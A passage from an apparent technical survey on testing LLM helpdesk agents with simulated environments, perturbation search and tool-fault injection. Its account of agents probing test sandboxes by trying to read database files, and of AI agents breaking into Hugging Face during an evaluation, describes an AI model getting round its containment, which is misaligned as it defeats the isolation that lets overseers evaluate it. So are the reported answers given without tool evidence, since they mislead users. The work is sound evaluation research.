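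This error rate matters less for Gecko's own purpose, which is to let an agent rehearse a plan before it calls the real tools. On one tool-calling benchmark, rehearsing this way raised GPT-4o's score from 76.9% to 84.6%. A release test needs more accuracy because a failure it misses may reach customers.

Snowglobe, a commercial simulator made by Guardrails AI, needs only a description of the agent and its tools, though developers can add real conversations. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) explains how it produces tool responses. Snowglobe first infers how the tools relate to one another, then gives each simulated customer some personal data and a plan for how that data should change. When the agent requests a refund, for example, the model playing the customer also writes the payment system's response.

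That response doesn't come from a database, so the refund exists only in the conversation and the simulated customer's data. This keeps each conversation separate and requires little setup. But as Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't test the real backend's behaviour, delays, stored state or side effects. The shop would still have to test its payment code separately.

Attempts to make a simulator more consistent can also introduce errors. In *Simulate to Generalize*, Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier system that stores one response for each distinct call and reuses it. If the agent looks up an order before and after a refund, it gets the same record both times, so the refund seems to have had no effect. Their simulator, SimSAT, instead gives the model the earlier calls to the same application, and a second check compares each new response with them.

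SimSAT is meant for producing training data, not for testing agents before release. Models trained on its 13,500 simulated runs improved on two unseen benchmarks that use working services. Simulated responses can evidently be accurate enough to teach an agent something useful, but this result doesn't show that they can reliably confirm whether an agent pays the right refund.

### How accurately language models simulate tools

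Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured this accuracy directly in *EnvSimBench*. They ran an agent in environments with working code, such as a login system and a set of investment records, and saved the state before and after each tool call. They selected 400 calls from 167 environments and gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the full starting state, the call and the tool's source code. Each model predicted the tool's response and every change to the stored data, and a program compared these predictions with what the code had done.

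The models correctly left the state alone on 99% to 100% of the 100 calls that changed nothing, but correctly predicted the new state on only 10% to 23% of the 300 calls that changed something. Results were similar with the models' reasoning modes turned on, between 19% and 25%.

The team then built a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes, from 0 to 12. Some of the results were:

| Changes to the stored data | Correct final state, lowest to highest of the seven models |
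|---|---|
| 0 | 98% to 100% |
| 1 | 53% to 81% |
| 2 | 22% to 39% |
| 3 | 0% to 30% |
| 5 | 1% to 6% |
| 7 | 6% to 24% |
| 12 | 0% to 10% |

The kettle refund changes a payment, a balance, an order's status and a log, so it belongs in the lower part of this table. Difficulty depends on more than the number of changes, which may help explain the partial recovery at seven. In the original set, Liu and colleagues found that the models did better on calls that repeat one simple change, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

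When the models got the state wrong, they often still got the response right. For four of the models, this was true of 50% to 64% of the wrong predictions on calls with three or more changes. In the larger set, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the right response to all 100 calls with three changes but never the right final state. In the helpdesk example, the agent would read that the refund had succeeded while the simulated balance still stood at $60. A second refund might then go through in the test, and the messages would not reveal the simulator's error.

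The models also invented rules. In one case, the tool's code accepted three new wildlife observations, but four models rejected them. DeepSeek-V3.2 called them duplicates recorded within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. The other three models described valid latitudes as invalid. In a refund test, a mistake like this could make a correct agent fail.

Exact matching is strict, because one wrong field makes the whole state wrong. Some fields also contain clock times or generated identifiers that no model could predict. These fields appeared in only 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes, so they cannot explain most of those failures. In other respects, the test was easier than ordinary simulation, because the models could read the tool's source code and started each prediction from the correct state, so earlier mistakes could not accumulate.

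Newer models may do better, but current evidence suggests that developers should keep balances, permissions and other important state in a database. They should use language models for parts of the environment where several responses would be acceptable, such as a customer's messages.

### Deciding whether a run passed

A database also makes the oracle simpler. ClawsBench saves a snapshot before each task, and a program checks the state afterwards, for example whether the agent sent an email to the right person. Scores on safety tasks run from −1 to 1. Harmful actions, such as sharing a confidential file with an outsider, give a negative score, and doing nothing gives zero.

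An agent can have a low rate of unsafe actions simply because it does very little. Without instructions on how to use the services, the six models in OpenClaw took unsafe actions in 0% to 4% of the safety runs, but they also completed only 0% to 8% of the ordinary tasks. With instructions, they took unsafe actions in 7% to 23% of the safety runs and completed 39% to 63% of the ordinary tasks. The low rate of unsafe actions without instructions is therefore weak evidence that the agents were careful. Li and colleagues also report how many safety tasks the agent completed without harm, which distinguishes safe agents from inactive ones.

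Checking the final state misses corrupt successes, such as a run that ends in the correct state even though the agent misstated the returns policy, so developers also need contracts on the trace.

If a language model writes the tool responses, there may be no reliable final state to inspect, so the oracle has to rely more on the conversation. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) at the business communications company Dialpad show how much the choice of oracle can matter in such cases. They extracted common workflows from about 350,000 real support transcripts and turned them into 500 test scenarios with simulated tools that can also return deliberate failures.

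A rule-based test checked whether the agent had called the required tools, had avoided getting stuck trying to use an unavailable one and had ended the conversation. Five LLM judges then assessed whether it had completed the task, followed the workflow and avoided claiming actions it had not taken. Ministral 8B passed 86.8% of the scenarios under the rules but an average of 10.8% under the judges, so an agent can evidently make all the right calls and still handle the request badly.

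The judges also disagreed with one another. All five ranked GPT-5.4 first of the 17 models, but its pass rate varied from 33.8% to 58.6% depending on the judge. Across pairs of judges, agreement on individual runs averaged 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. An environment like this can help a developer choose between two agents, but it is a much weaker basis for claiming, for example, that an agent fails in fewer than 5% of conversations.

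Laskar and colleagues also kept only scenarios that GPT-5.5 had been able to complete. This removes impossible tasks, but it may remove difficult ones that real customers bring too.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

A simulated customer is usually a language model with instructions that describe a person, a problem and a goal. Alcobaça and colleagues compared Snowglobe's simulated customers with real ones at Nubank, a digital bank whose agent answers questions about card deliveries in Brazil. They used 1,000 simulated and 4,000 real conversations, and configured the simulator with a separate set of real conversations.

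| User messages in a conversation | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of words | 19 | 111 |
| Conversations with at most 50 words | 89.0% | 22.4% |
| Median number of messages | 3 | 6 |

About a quarter of the real customers sent only one message. A real helpdesk customer might write "kettle broken" and never reply again, while a simulated one explains the fault, gives the order number and stays to discuss the refund. Tests with such talkative customers may overstate how well the agent handles missing information. They may also make the agent look worse in other ways, because a longer conversation gives it more chances to make a mistake.

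Human readers sometimes mistook the simulated conversations for real ones. Seven experts classified 50 real and 50 simulated conversations without seeing the tool calls. They correctly identified 42 of the real ones and 35 of the simulated ones, an accuracy of 77%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Simulated users may differ from real ones in more than length. Alcobaça and colleagues cite earlier research in which simulated users raised an agent's score by revealing information they should have withheld, or lost track of their own goals. They also describe *RealUserSim* (2026), which addresses the gap by basing its simulated users on behaviour in real conversations. Laskar and colleagues used one model to play the customer in every test. This makes the comparison between agents fairer, but any unusual behaviour by that model affects every result.

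The agent's own behaviour may change too, because models may act differently when they recognise a test.

### Do the results carry over to production?

The Nubank study provides the most direct evidence because it includes results from live customers. Most of its authors work at Nubank, but two work at Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe and so has a commercial interest in the findings. The paper's full title refers to a "140M scale" without defining it. The tests were much smaller, with at most about 28,000 sessions in a live comparison.

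The study first looked back at four versions of the card delivery agent that Nubank had already deployed. GPT-4.1 mini judged 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each version on five criteria, such as whether the agent had failed to reissue a card correctly. The team also built a simpler simulator by prompting one language model to play the customer and write the tool responses. The average failure scores, where lower is better, were:

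| Agent version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.331 | 0.453 |
| 2 | 0.437 | 0.556 | 0.432 |
| 3 | 0.363 | 0.338 | 0.379 |
| 4 | 0.297 | 0.303 | 0.457 |

Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst versions but reversed the other two. The simpler simulator gave its worst score to version 4, which had done best with real customers. A simulator's design can therefore change which version developers choose to release.

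Alcobaça and colleagues call the 0.74 correlation between Snowglobe and production high. But with only four versions, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 26% of the time. A random ranking would match the production ranking at least as well as Snowglobe's did one time in six. Snowglobe also exaggerated the difference between the best and worst versions, which was 0.25 in simulation and 0.14 in production. The results support using Snowglobe to look for large differences, but not to predict an agent's failure rate in production.

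The team then used simulation to develop a new agent that handles a wider range of card requests. They measured how often each of five versions transferred a customer to a human unnecessarily. The rate was 22.4% of simulated conversations for the first version and 16.0% for the best. In a live test against the old card delivery agent, the new agent increased the share of sessions completed without a request for human help by 4.9 percentage points. A customer satisfaction score, which runs from −100 to 100, rose by 36.7 points.

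These are large improvements for customers, but they do not directly test the simulator's prediction. The simulation compared versions of the new agent with each other, while the live test compared the new agent with the old one. A better design, more tools or a stronger model could account for the gain. Nubank also did not test the rejected versions on live customers, so the study cannot show how often simulation rejects a good version.

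A second live test came closer. The team simulated more than 16,000 conversations with 29 configurations of open-weight models, which companies can run on their own servers, and chose Qwen3.5-122B as a possible replacement for GPT-5.2. Qwen left 22.6% of simulated conversations incomplete, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.2. But it failed to retrieve the right information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2. The team improved the prompt to reduce this weakness before trying the model with customers.

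In the live test, Qwen raised the share of sessions completed without human help by another 8.8 points, with no clear change in satisfaction. This time, the simulation and the live test compared the same two models, although the prompt had changed in between. The result is encouraging, though it covers only one candidate, and it shows that finding a weakness before release is useful in practice.

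However, neither live measure rules out false success, because a customer who wrongly believes a new card is on its way may leave satisfied without asking for a human. The helpdesk can use simulation to narrow the choice of agents and then a small live trial to measure how customers respond, but the shop still needs a separate check on the money.

### Keeping the test isolated

A test environment has to keep the agent away from real systems and from the test's own answers. An agent that could edit the simulated database directly could make an order look refunded without using the refund tool, and an oracle that checks only the final state would pass the run.

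Li and colleagues found that agents based on all six models probed the test environment, in some cases by trying to open the services' database files. ClawsBench stores those files where the agent's account has no permission to read them, and no attempt succeeded in 7,224 runs. Agents that tried to get around the restrictions often went on to score highly on their tasks, so developers would not have noticed the attempts from the scores alone.

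In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An investigation that August by the evaluation group METR showed that test environments need real isolation.

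## Stress testing as a search for small changes that cause failure

An agent that refunds the broken kettle correctly in a simulated environment may still get the refund wrong if the customer words the email differently or mentions a second order. In stress testing, developers take a task the agent handles well, make small changes (perturbations) to what it reads, and search for the smallest change that leads it to break a contract.

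### The search problem

A perturbation schedule $\delta$ lists the changes and the steps at which they apply. Paduraru and colleagues define stress testing as finding the cheapest schedule that makes a run fail:

$$\delta^* \in \arg\min_{\delta}\ \text{cost}(\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{Fail}(\tau(x,\delta,\Pi)) = 1$$

Here $x$ is the task, $\Pi$ is the mediator's policy and $\tau$ is the resulting trace. Fail equals 1 if the trace breaks at least one trace contract. The cost of the changes at each step is

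$$\text{cost}(\delta_t) = c_{\text{tok}}\,|\Delta\text{tokens}| + c_{\text{hook}}\,n_{\text{hooks}} + c_{\text{mag}}\,\eta.$$

The first term counts changed tokens. The second counts activated fault hooks, which are points where the harness can interfere with a tool or another interface, for example by delaying a response. The third measures the size $\eta$ of a change to a response, such as the share of its fields that differ. The total over all steps must stay within a budget $B$, because otherwise the search could cause a failure trivially, for example by deleting the customer's email.

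The weights $c$ put these different changes on one scale. Paduraru and colleagues leave the choice of weights to the developer, so a budget of 5 in one company's tests can't be compared with a budget of 5 in another's.

| What changes | Possible perturbations | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and context | Reword the request, make it ambiguous, reorder its conditions, add irrelevant details, insert untrusted text | Number of changed tokens |
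| Retrieval results | Shuffle the top results, add near-duplicates, alter ranking scores, cut off evidence | Number of changed results |

The framework has similar operators for tool faults and memory.

Developers also need to know the right outcome after each change. Rewording the kettle email leaves the correct refund at $60. If a change removes the order number, the agent should ask for it. A test that still requires an immediate refund would then count correct behaviour as a failure.

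### A search on the helpdesk agent

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a changed token counts as 0.1 toward the budget, a hook counts as 2, $c_{\text{mag}}$ is 1 and the budget is 5. The customer with the $60 kettle also has an earlier order for a $75 toaster, and retrieval returns both records with the kettle first. The contract is that a refund never exceeds the order's value.

| Perturbation | Cost | Result |
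|---|---|---|
| Reword the email (10 tokens) | 1.0 | $60 refund, pass |
| Add a sentence about the toaster (15 tokens) | 1.5 | $60 refund, pass |
| Put the toaster's record first (one hook, $\eta = 0.5$) | 2.5 | $60 refund, pass |
| Reword the email and put the toaster first | 3.5 | $60 refund, pass |
| Add the sentence and put the toaster first | 4.0 | $75 refund on the kettle order, fail |

The search then looks for a smaller failing schedule. Cutting the toaster sentence to six tokens lowers the schedule's size score to 3.1, and the agent still refunds $75. This is the smallest failing schedule found so far, but a smaller one may exist.

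### Ways to search

Random fuzzing samples schedules within the budget. It is simple and easy to run in parallel, but it rarely finds failures that need a particular combination. With 30 possible perturbations there are 435 pairs, so if only one pair causes a failure, 200 randomly drawn pairs have about a 37% chance of including it.

Beam search starts with single perturbations, keeps the few most promising and adds a second change to each. Evolutionary search keeps a larger set of schedules and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. Both need a graded score. In the kettle example, each change passes when tested alone, so a pass-or-fail result can't rank them. Paduraru and colleagues therefore add up the broken step contracts, weighted by severity. If putting the toaster first leads to a needless lookup that breaks a minor step contract, that change scores higher than one that breaks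 none, and the search can keep it.

In *STELLAR* (2026), evolutionary search found more failing inputs than random, combinatorial and coverage-based methods in two LLM applications. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) uses an LLM judge to score each response from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe) during the search, and a separate yes-or-no judge to decide afterwards which tests failed. Every method gets the same two hours, so none has the advantage of a longer search. These experiments looked for bad text responses, so they are only indirect evidence about bad tool calls. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) applies a related kind of search to agent memory.

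An adaptive search chooses its next change while the agent is running. After each step it receives a few fields from the trace, such as the type of action, the tool called and the contract results, but not the customer's text. It could wait until the agent has looked up the kettle order and only then reorder the next retrieval. Paduraru and colleagues express its goal as

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(\text{Vio}_t - \beta\,\text{cost}(\delta_t)\big)\Big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Instab}], \qquad \sum_t \text{cost}(\delta_t) \le B.$$

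$\text{Vio}_t$ is the severity-weighted count of step contracts broken at step $t$, $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for larger changes. The last term penalises schedules whose results vary between repeats, because developers want failures they can reproduce. But pass/fail results vary most when a schedule fails half the time, so a large $\lambda$ could steer the search away from a change that makes half of all refunds wrong.

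*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones, instead of adapting within a run. The method extracts policy conditions from a customer-service agent's replies, such as a rule that customers must give two of four personal details before the agent changes their account. It pairs each condition with an instruction such as "omit one required input", which can turn the request into one the agent must refuse. One experiment had 11,466 pairs and only 400 attempts. A bandit algorithm, which favours options that have worked while still trying uncertain ones, chose the instructions. It learned from whether each pair produced a test and whether the agent passed.

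AdaT²'s tests detected all eight policy faults that the researchers had planted in an airline agent and four of eight in a retail agent, while an earlier method, AgentEval, detected five and two. But AdaT²'s suites had more than three times as many tests and used different targets, so the comparison doesn't show how much adaptive search itself helped. Depending on the domain, 62.7% to 83.3% of AdaT²'s tests were valid boundary tests whose expected behaviour followed from the agent's actual policy, tools or knowledge base. Developers therefore still have to check a reported failure before they change the agent.

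### The robustness curve

A robustness curve shows how often the agent succeeds as the perturbation budget grows. For each budget $B$, Paduraru and colleagues propose choosing perturbation schedules that cost at most $B$, running every task with several random seeds, and calculating

$$R(B) = \frac{\text{runs in which the agent completes its task}}{\text{all runs}}.$$

The schedules can be drawn at random or found by a search. Invented results for the helpdesk agent might be:

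| Budget $B$ | Success, random perturbations | Success, searched perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 94% | 88% |
| 4 | 91% | 71% |
| 6 | 87% | 58% |

Averaged over the budget range, success is about 92% with random perturbations and 79% with searched ones. The random column shows success under typical small changes, while the searched column shows success under the worst ones the search found. A poor search makes the agent look more robust, so two agents' curves are comparable only if both faced the same search with the same number of runs.

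The curve also measures only task completion, although the search is meant to find broken contracts. If a perturbation makes the agent skip a required check but still pay the right refund, the curve stays the same. Developers should therefore plot contract compliance as well.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose the agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on each run, independently. The probability of at least one success in $k$ runs is pass@k, and the probability that all $k$ succeed is pass^k. For eight runs:

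$$\text{pass@}8 = 1 - 0.1^8 \approx 99.999999\%, \qquad \text{pass}^8 = 0.9^8 \approx 43\%.$$

Pass@k measures capability, and pass^k measures reliability. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several versions of a program and keep the one that works. Paduraru and colleagues propose a version of pass@k as a robustness metric, but pass^k is more useful for actions with side effects, because a shop, for example, can't send several refunds and keep only the correct one.

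Developers can estimate both from $n$ runs with $c$ successes, using the formulas that Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) apply in *Humanity's First Exam*:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With five successes in six runs and $k = 4$, pass@4 is 100% and pass^4 is 33%.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k scores. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 43%, but one that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^8 of 90%. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the second agent is easier to deploy because developers can identify the failing tasks and add safeguards for them.

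### Rare failures and failing seeds

If 300 independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1% by the $3/n$ rule. Paduraru and colleagues recommend Wilson or Clopper–Pearson intervals. For the same 300 runs, the two-sided 95% upper limits are 1.3% (Wilson) and 1.2% (Clopper–Pearson).

Repeating a few tasks gives less information than running the same number of different tasks. If the 300 runs are 30 emails with ten repeats each, and failure depends mainly on the email, the evidence is closer to that from 30 independent runs and the limit rises to about 10%. A search is designed to find unusual emails, so its failure rate does not estimate the rate in production.

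A single failing run is weak evidence that the perturbation caused the failure. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two runs of the same task without any fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. If an agent fails 2% of ordinary runs, a search that tries 200 schedules once each will record about four failures even if none of the perturbations has any effect.

The developer should therefore repeat the task with and without the perturbation, using new seeds and leaving the run that first failed out of the count. If the agent overpays in 9 of 20 perturbed runs and 0 of 20 ordinary ones, the toaster sentence and the reordered records very probably matter.

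### ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines repetition, rewording and tool faults in one test. Its reliability surface $R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda)$ gives the average pass^k at rewording level $\varepsilon$ and fault level $\lambda$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the test replaces words with synonyms, changes date formats and reorders conditions. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it also adds distractions, corrections and full paraphrases. At $\lambda = 0.2$, it injects a fault, such as a timeout, a rate limit or a partial response, into about 15% to 20% of tool calls.

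Gupta judges success by the final state. For a request to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob, a program checks that the cheapest flight has a confirmed reservation in Bob's name. If the request is reworded, the agent may call different tools or write a different reply, provided it reaches an equivalent state. Software testers call this kind of rule a metamorphic relation. The same check works for many wordings, but like any check of the final state, it misses corrupt successes.

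The main experiment used 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and e-commerce. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each ran in two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates reasoning and actions, and Reflexion, which adds reflection on failures. Each combination was tested at three rewording levels and two fault levels, with two repeats, for 960 runs. Another 320 runs compared types of fault, for a total of 1,280.

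| Model | Success with original wording | Success at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.9% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 88.8% |

The increase in failures from rewording is the best-supported result. Gemini's failures rose from 5 to 19 in 160 runs, and GPT-4o shows a similar pattern. But the runs repeat the same 20 tasks, so a few difficult tasks could account for much of the increase.

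The results on faults are weaker. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.2 lowered reliability by 7.5% for ReAct and 10% for Reflexion. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a difference that chance would produce about one time in eight. Gupta concludes that rate limits are the most damaging fault because agents passed 75 of 80 runs with only rate limits and 77 of 80 with mixed faults, a difference of two runs.

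The measured surface is also small, since Gupta tested only $k = 2$ and left out the heaviest rewording level, $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The paper gives 96.88% both as a single-run success rate and as the pass^2 rate without faults or rewording. The second use can't be right, because that condition had 40 pairs of runs and 96.88% of 40 is not a whole number. Gupta also advises developers to expect 70% to 80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but the experiments include no production data. ReliabilityBench is more useful as a test design than as a source of failure rates.

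### Results on newer models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answers earlier researchers had verified. They ran each task five times and also used five paraphrases. Consistency across runs remained low even for recent models. Most models handled tool faults and changed data formats well, but many lost accuracy when the wording changed.

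The result on faults is partly due to the test's design. In the published pseudocode, 20% of calls meet a fault, but the test software retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent therefore receives an error in only about $0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 2\%$ of calls. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with models more sensitive to noise from tools than from users. The two kinds of change are not measured on a common scale, so neither result establishes which is generally more dangerous.

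Kelly and colleagues tested still newer models in November 2026, on 136 families of four closely related prompts. They calculated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, for 16 successes in total. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of 18 models, achieved this on 92.4% of families and could solve at least one prompt in every family. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind it on single answers but 29.4 points behind on the 16-success measure.

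On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six recorded runs, and the rest from prompts it failed only sometimes. Testing one wording repeatedly, or each wording only once, would therefore miss many failures. The prompts were single questions without tools, and the researchers chose them because earlier models had failed on them, so the percentages do not apply to a helpdesk agent.

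### Do searched perturbations resemble what users do?

Many perturbations start from a simulated customer's message, which may already be too easy for the agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were more cooperative and more alike than the people, gave complete information early and rarely objected to the agent's mistakes. Agents also succeeded more often with simulated customers. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also warns that agents' scores depend on which model plays the user.

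Rewording alone does not close this gap. Rabanser and colleagues asked GPT-4o for realistic typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, but required every paraphrase to keep all the original information, whereas real customers often leave some of it out. A search can also test unrealistic cases by combining changes that are each plausible but almost never occur together.

Developers can reduce both problems by starting from real emails, with personal data removed, and by checking how often each kind of change appears in their logs. Suppose one email in 500 mentions another purchase and leads retrieval to return the wrong order first. If the agent overpays in 45% of such cases, a shop that receives 10,000 emails a month can expect about nine overpayments a month. Developers can find the failing combination through the search and estimate the 45% from repeated runs, but they need real traffic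 to estimate the one-in-500 rate.

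## Injecting tool faults and interpreting the results

A payment service can time out, or an order database can return last week's record, even when the customer's email is clear. Developers can inject such faults on purpose. Gupta traces this practice to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of programs that caused failures in the company's production systems.

### An injector on the tool-call path

An injector is a program that sits between the agent and its tools. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, describe one called MCP-Injector. It behaves like an MCP server towards the agent and like an MCP client towards the real server, so developers don't have to change either of them. When the helpdesk agent looks up the kettle order, the injector goes through four stages:

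1. **Observe.** It reads the tool's name and arguments.
2. **Decide.** It picks a fault or none, using configured probabilities, any fault already in force and a seeded random number generator.
3. **Act.** For an explicit error, it can answer without contacting the real server. For a wrong value, it forwards the call and alters the result on the way back.
4. **Record.** It logs the fault, so that developers know which calls it affected.

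The injector can also forward everything unchanged. Developers need baseline runs in this mode because they could otherwise mistake a delay caused by the injector itself for the effect of a fault.

The table applies MCP-Injector's six fault types to the lookup. The last column gives each type's share of the 13,824 faults with known persistence that Iannillo and colleagues found in public discussions of MCP servers.

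| Fault | What the agent receives | Share of reported faults |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | "Access denied" instead of the order | 71.2% |
| Wrong value | An order in the right format that shows $90 instead of $60 | 13.7% |
| Silence | Nothing, because the call never returns | 8.2% |
| Invalid format | A number where the schema promises text | 4.0% |
| Delay | The right order, 30 seconds late | 1.5% |
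| Minor mistake | The right order with a few wrong characters | 1.4% |

Faults also differ in persistence. A permanent fault recurs on every call until somebody repairs the cause, a transient fault goes away by itself, and an intermittent fault comes and goes. The agent should usually retry after a transient fault, but after a permanent one it has to find another tool or tell the customer it can't help. An agent that always retries would do well in a test with only transient faults, but would keep retrying in production when the order system is down for the afternoon.

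### When a fault counts as contained

An agent doesn't have to complete its task to handle a fault well. If the order system is down, handing the kettle email to a person is a good result. Paduraru and colleagues therefore define containment separately from task success. A fault at step $t$ must satisfy

$$\text{Fault}_t \Rightarrow \exists\, t' \in [t,\ t+w]:\ \text{Detect}_{t'} \ \text{ and }\ \exists\, t'' \in [t',\ t'+w']:\ \text{Mitigate}_{t''}.$$

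The system has $w$ steps to detect the fault and record it in the trace, then another $w'$ steps to respond. It can retry after a pause, use a different service, make a new plan, ask the customer a question or escalate to a person. The final reply must also satisfy the relevant contracts.

Suppose the shop sets $w = 1$ and $w' = 2$, and the injector makes the first order lookup time out:

| Step | Event | Part of the rule |
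|---|---|---|
| 1 | The order lookup times out | Fault |
| 2 | The harness records the timeout and reports it to the agent | Detection, due by step 2 |
| 3 | The agent looks up the order again and finds the $60 kettle | Mitigation, due by step 4 |
| 4 | The agent checks a $60 refund | |
| 5 | The agent refunds $60 | |
| 6 | The agent confirms the refund to the customer | Final contracts hold |

The system has contained this fault. If the agent had drafted a reply in steps 3 and 4 and retried only at step 5, the retry would have come too late. If it had retried in time, received another timeout and then guessed a refund of $75, it would have met both deadlines but broken the refund contract, so the fault would again count as uncontained. A timeout on the refund call itself is harder to handle, because the payment may have gone through before the tool's response was lost.

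The containment rate is the number of contained faults divided by the number of injected faults. Suppose the shop injects 50 timeouts. The harness detects 48 in time, the agent responds in time to 43 of those, and 40 of those runs end within the contracts, so the containment rate is 40/50, or 80%. Paduraru and colleagues also propose reporting residual harm, meaning whether the final reply breaks a policy contract after a fault. This distinguishes faults that only slow the reply from faults that lead the agent to disclose an address.

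An agent that escalates every email to a person would contain nearly every fault, so developers should report task success alongside the containment rate. The rule also counts a fault as contained when the agent responds with a retry that can't work, provided the final reply breaks no contract. A permanent fault that affects ten calls in one run counts as ten faults, so a few long runs can dominate the result.

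Some faults are much easier to detect than others. The harness can detect a timeout without relying on the model. If the order system returns a price of $90 for a $60 kettle, the harness can't detect the error unless a contract compares the price with another record.

### Faults drawn from bug reports

To inject faults in realistic proportions, Iannillo and colleagues collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers in September 2025. After filtering, they had 57,240 threads of bug reports and proposed code changes. GPT-4o classified each thread by fault type and persistence, and two researchers labelled 117 threads by hand to check reliability. About three quarters of the threads described no fault. Of the faults with a known persistence, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient.

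These figures describe the faults people report, which differ from the faults that occur. A developer is unlikely to file a bug report about a timeout that disappeared on retry. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that permanent, reproducible faults are over-represented and call their mixture a stress profile. A team that wants to know how its agent handles ordinary timeouts should take the fault proportions from its own logs.

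The experiment used 25 tasks and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Each model ran in three harnesses, which the paper calls agent stacks: a planning agent from the benchmark MCP-Bench, OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangChain. Every combination ran with three seeds under three conditions (no injector, an injector that changed nothing, and an injector with faults), for 1,350 runs in total. GPT-4o mini scored each answer.

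Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still produced an answer in 88% to 97% of runs with faults, depending on the model and stack. Among runs that finished both with and without faults, the score fell by 57%, almost as much as it did overall, so most of the loss came from worse answers rather than from crashes or timeouts.

This result does not show a 60% loss of skill at handling faults, because many of the tasks became impossible. In most of the runs, the injector selected a permanent fault at the first tool call and applied it to every later call to any tool. If that fault was an explicit error, no retry or alternative tool could succeed. The injector also created wrong values by replacing about a third of the words in a result with random ones, which are easier to notice than a real stale price.

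The scoring also makes the result harder to interpret. In one run, an agent told the user that it couldn't query the map service and offered to try another approach. It received zero on every measure, although such a reply would count as reasonable under the containment rule. In another run, an agent converted units from memory without calling the conversion tool and scored 9.3 for task completion. Agents gave plausible answers without tool evidence in 27 of 450 runs with faults (6.0%), but also in 21 of 450 runs with the inactive injector. Iannillo and colleagues therefore also report a score that gives credit only if the agent used its tools appropriately. This score fell by 63%, compared with 58% without that condition.

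The larger model was no more tolerant of faults than the smaller one. It completed 91.1% of the runs with faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models also kept about the same share of their fault-free scores. The estimated difference was −0.01, but the 95% confidence interval, from −0.39 to 0.37, is wide enough to allow a large advantage for either model. The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is therefore stronger than its data justify. The study found no benefit from size in two models of one family, and it didn't test a frontier model.

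**Agent stack.** LangChain lost the least, and the other two stacks each lost almost a point more. Only one of these differences was significant, and only barely. MCP-Bench's planner also called tools more often, so its runs averaged 8.6 faults each, compared with about two for the other stacks. The evidence that the stack matters is suggestive, as Iannillo and colleagues also conclude.

In the cases examined, agents treated permanent faults as transient and retried with slightly different arguments. One agent wrote in its reasoning that access was probably denied for good and that it could stop, but it kept trying until it ran out of turns. A harness can prevent this by limiting retries and telling the agent when a service is down.

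The study reveals little about faults that go away by themselves, because transient and intermittent faults produced only 9 of the 1,905 injected events.

### Faults the agent could have recovered from

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery more directly with a benchmark called ToolMaze. It has 400 tasks with simulated tools, and its designers listed in advance the valid ways to complete each task. A fault is either explicit, such as a "not found" error, or implicit, such as a negative stock count in an otherwise normal response. It is also either transient, disappearing after one call, or persistent. An agent recovers if it retries the call after a transient fault, switches to another tool, or stops when no alternative exists.

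With a prompt that warned of possible tool failures, nine models recovered from faults at these average rates (the second row follows from the gaps the paper reports):

| | Fault disappears on retry | Fault persists |
|---|---|---|
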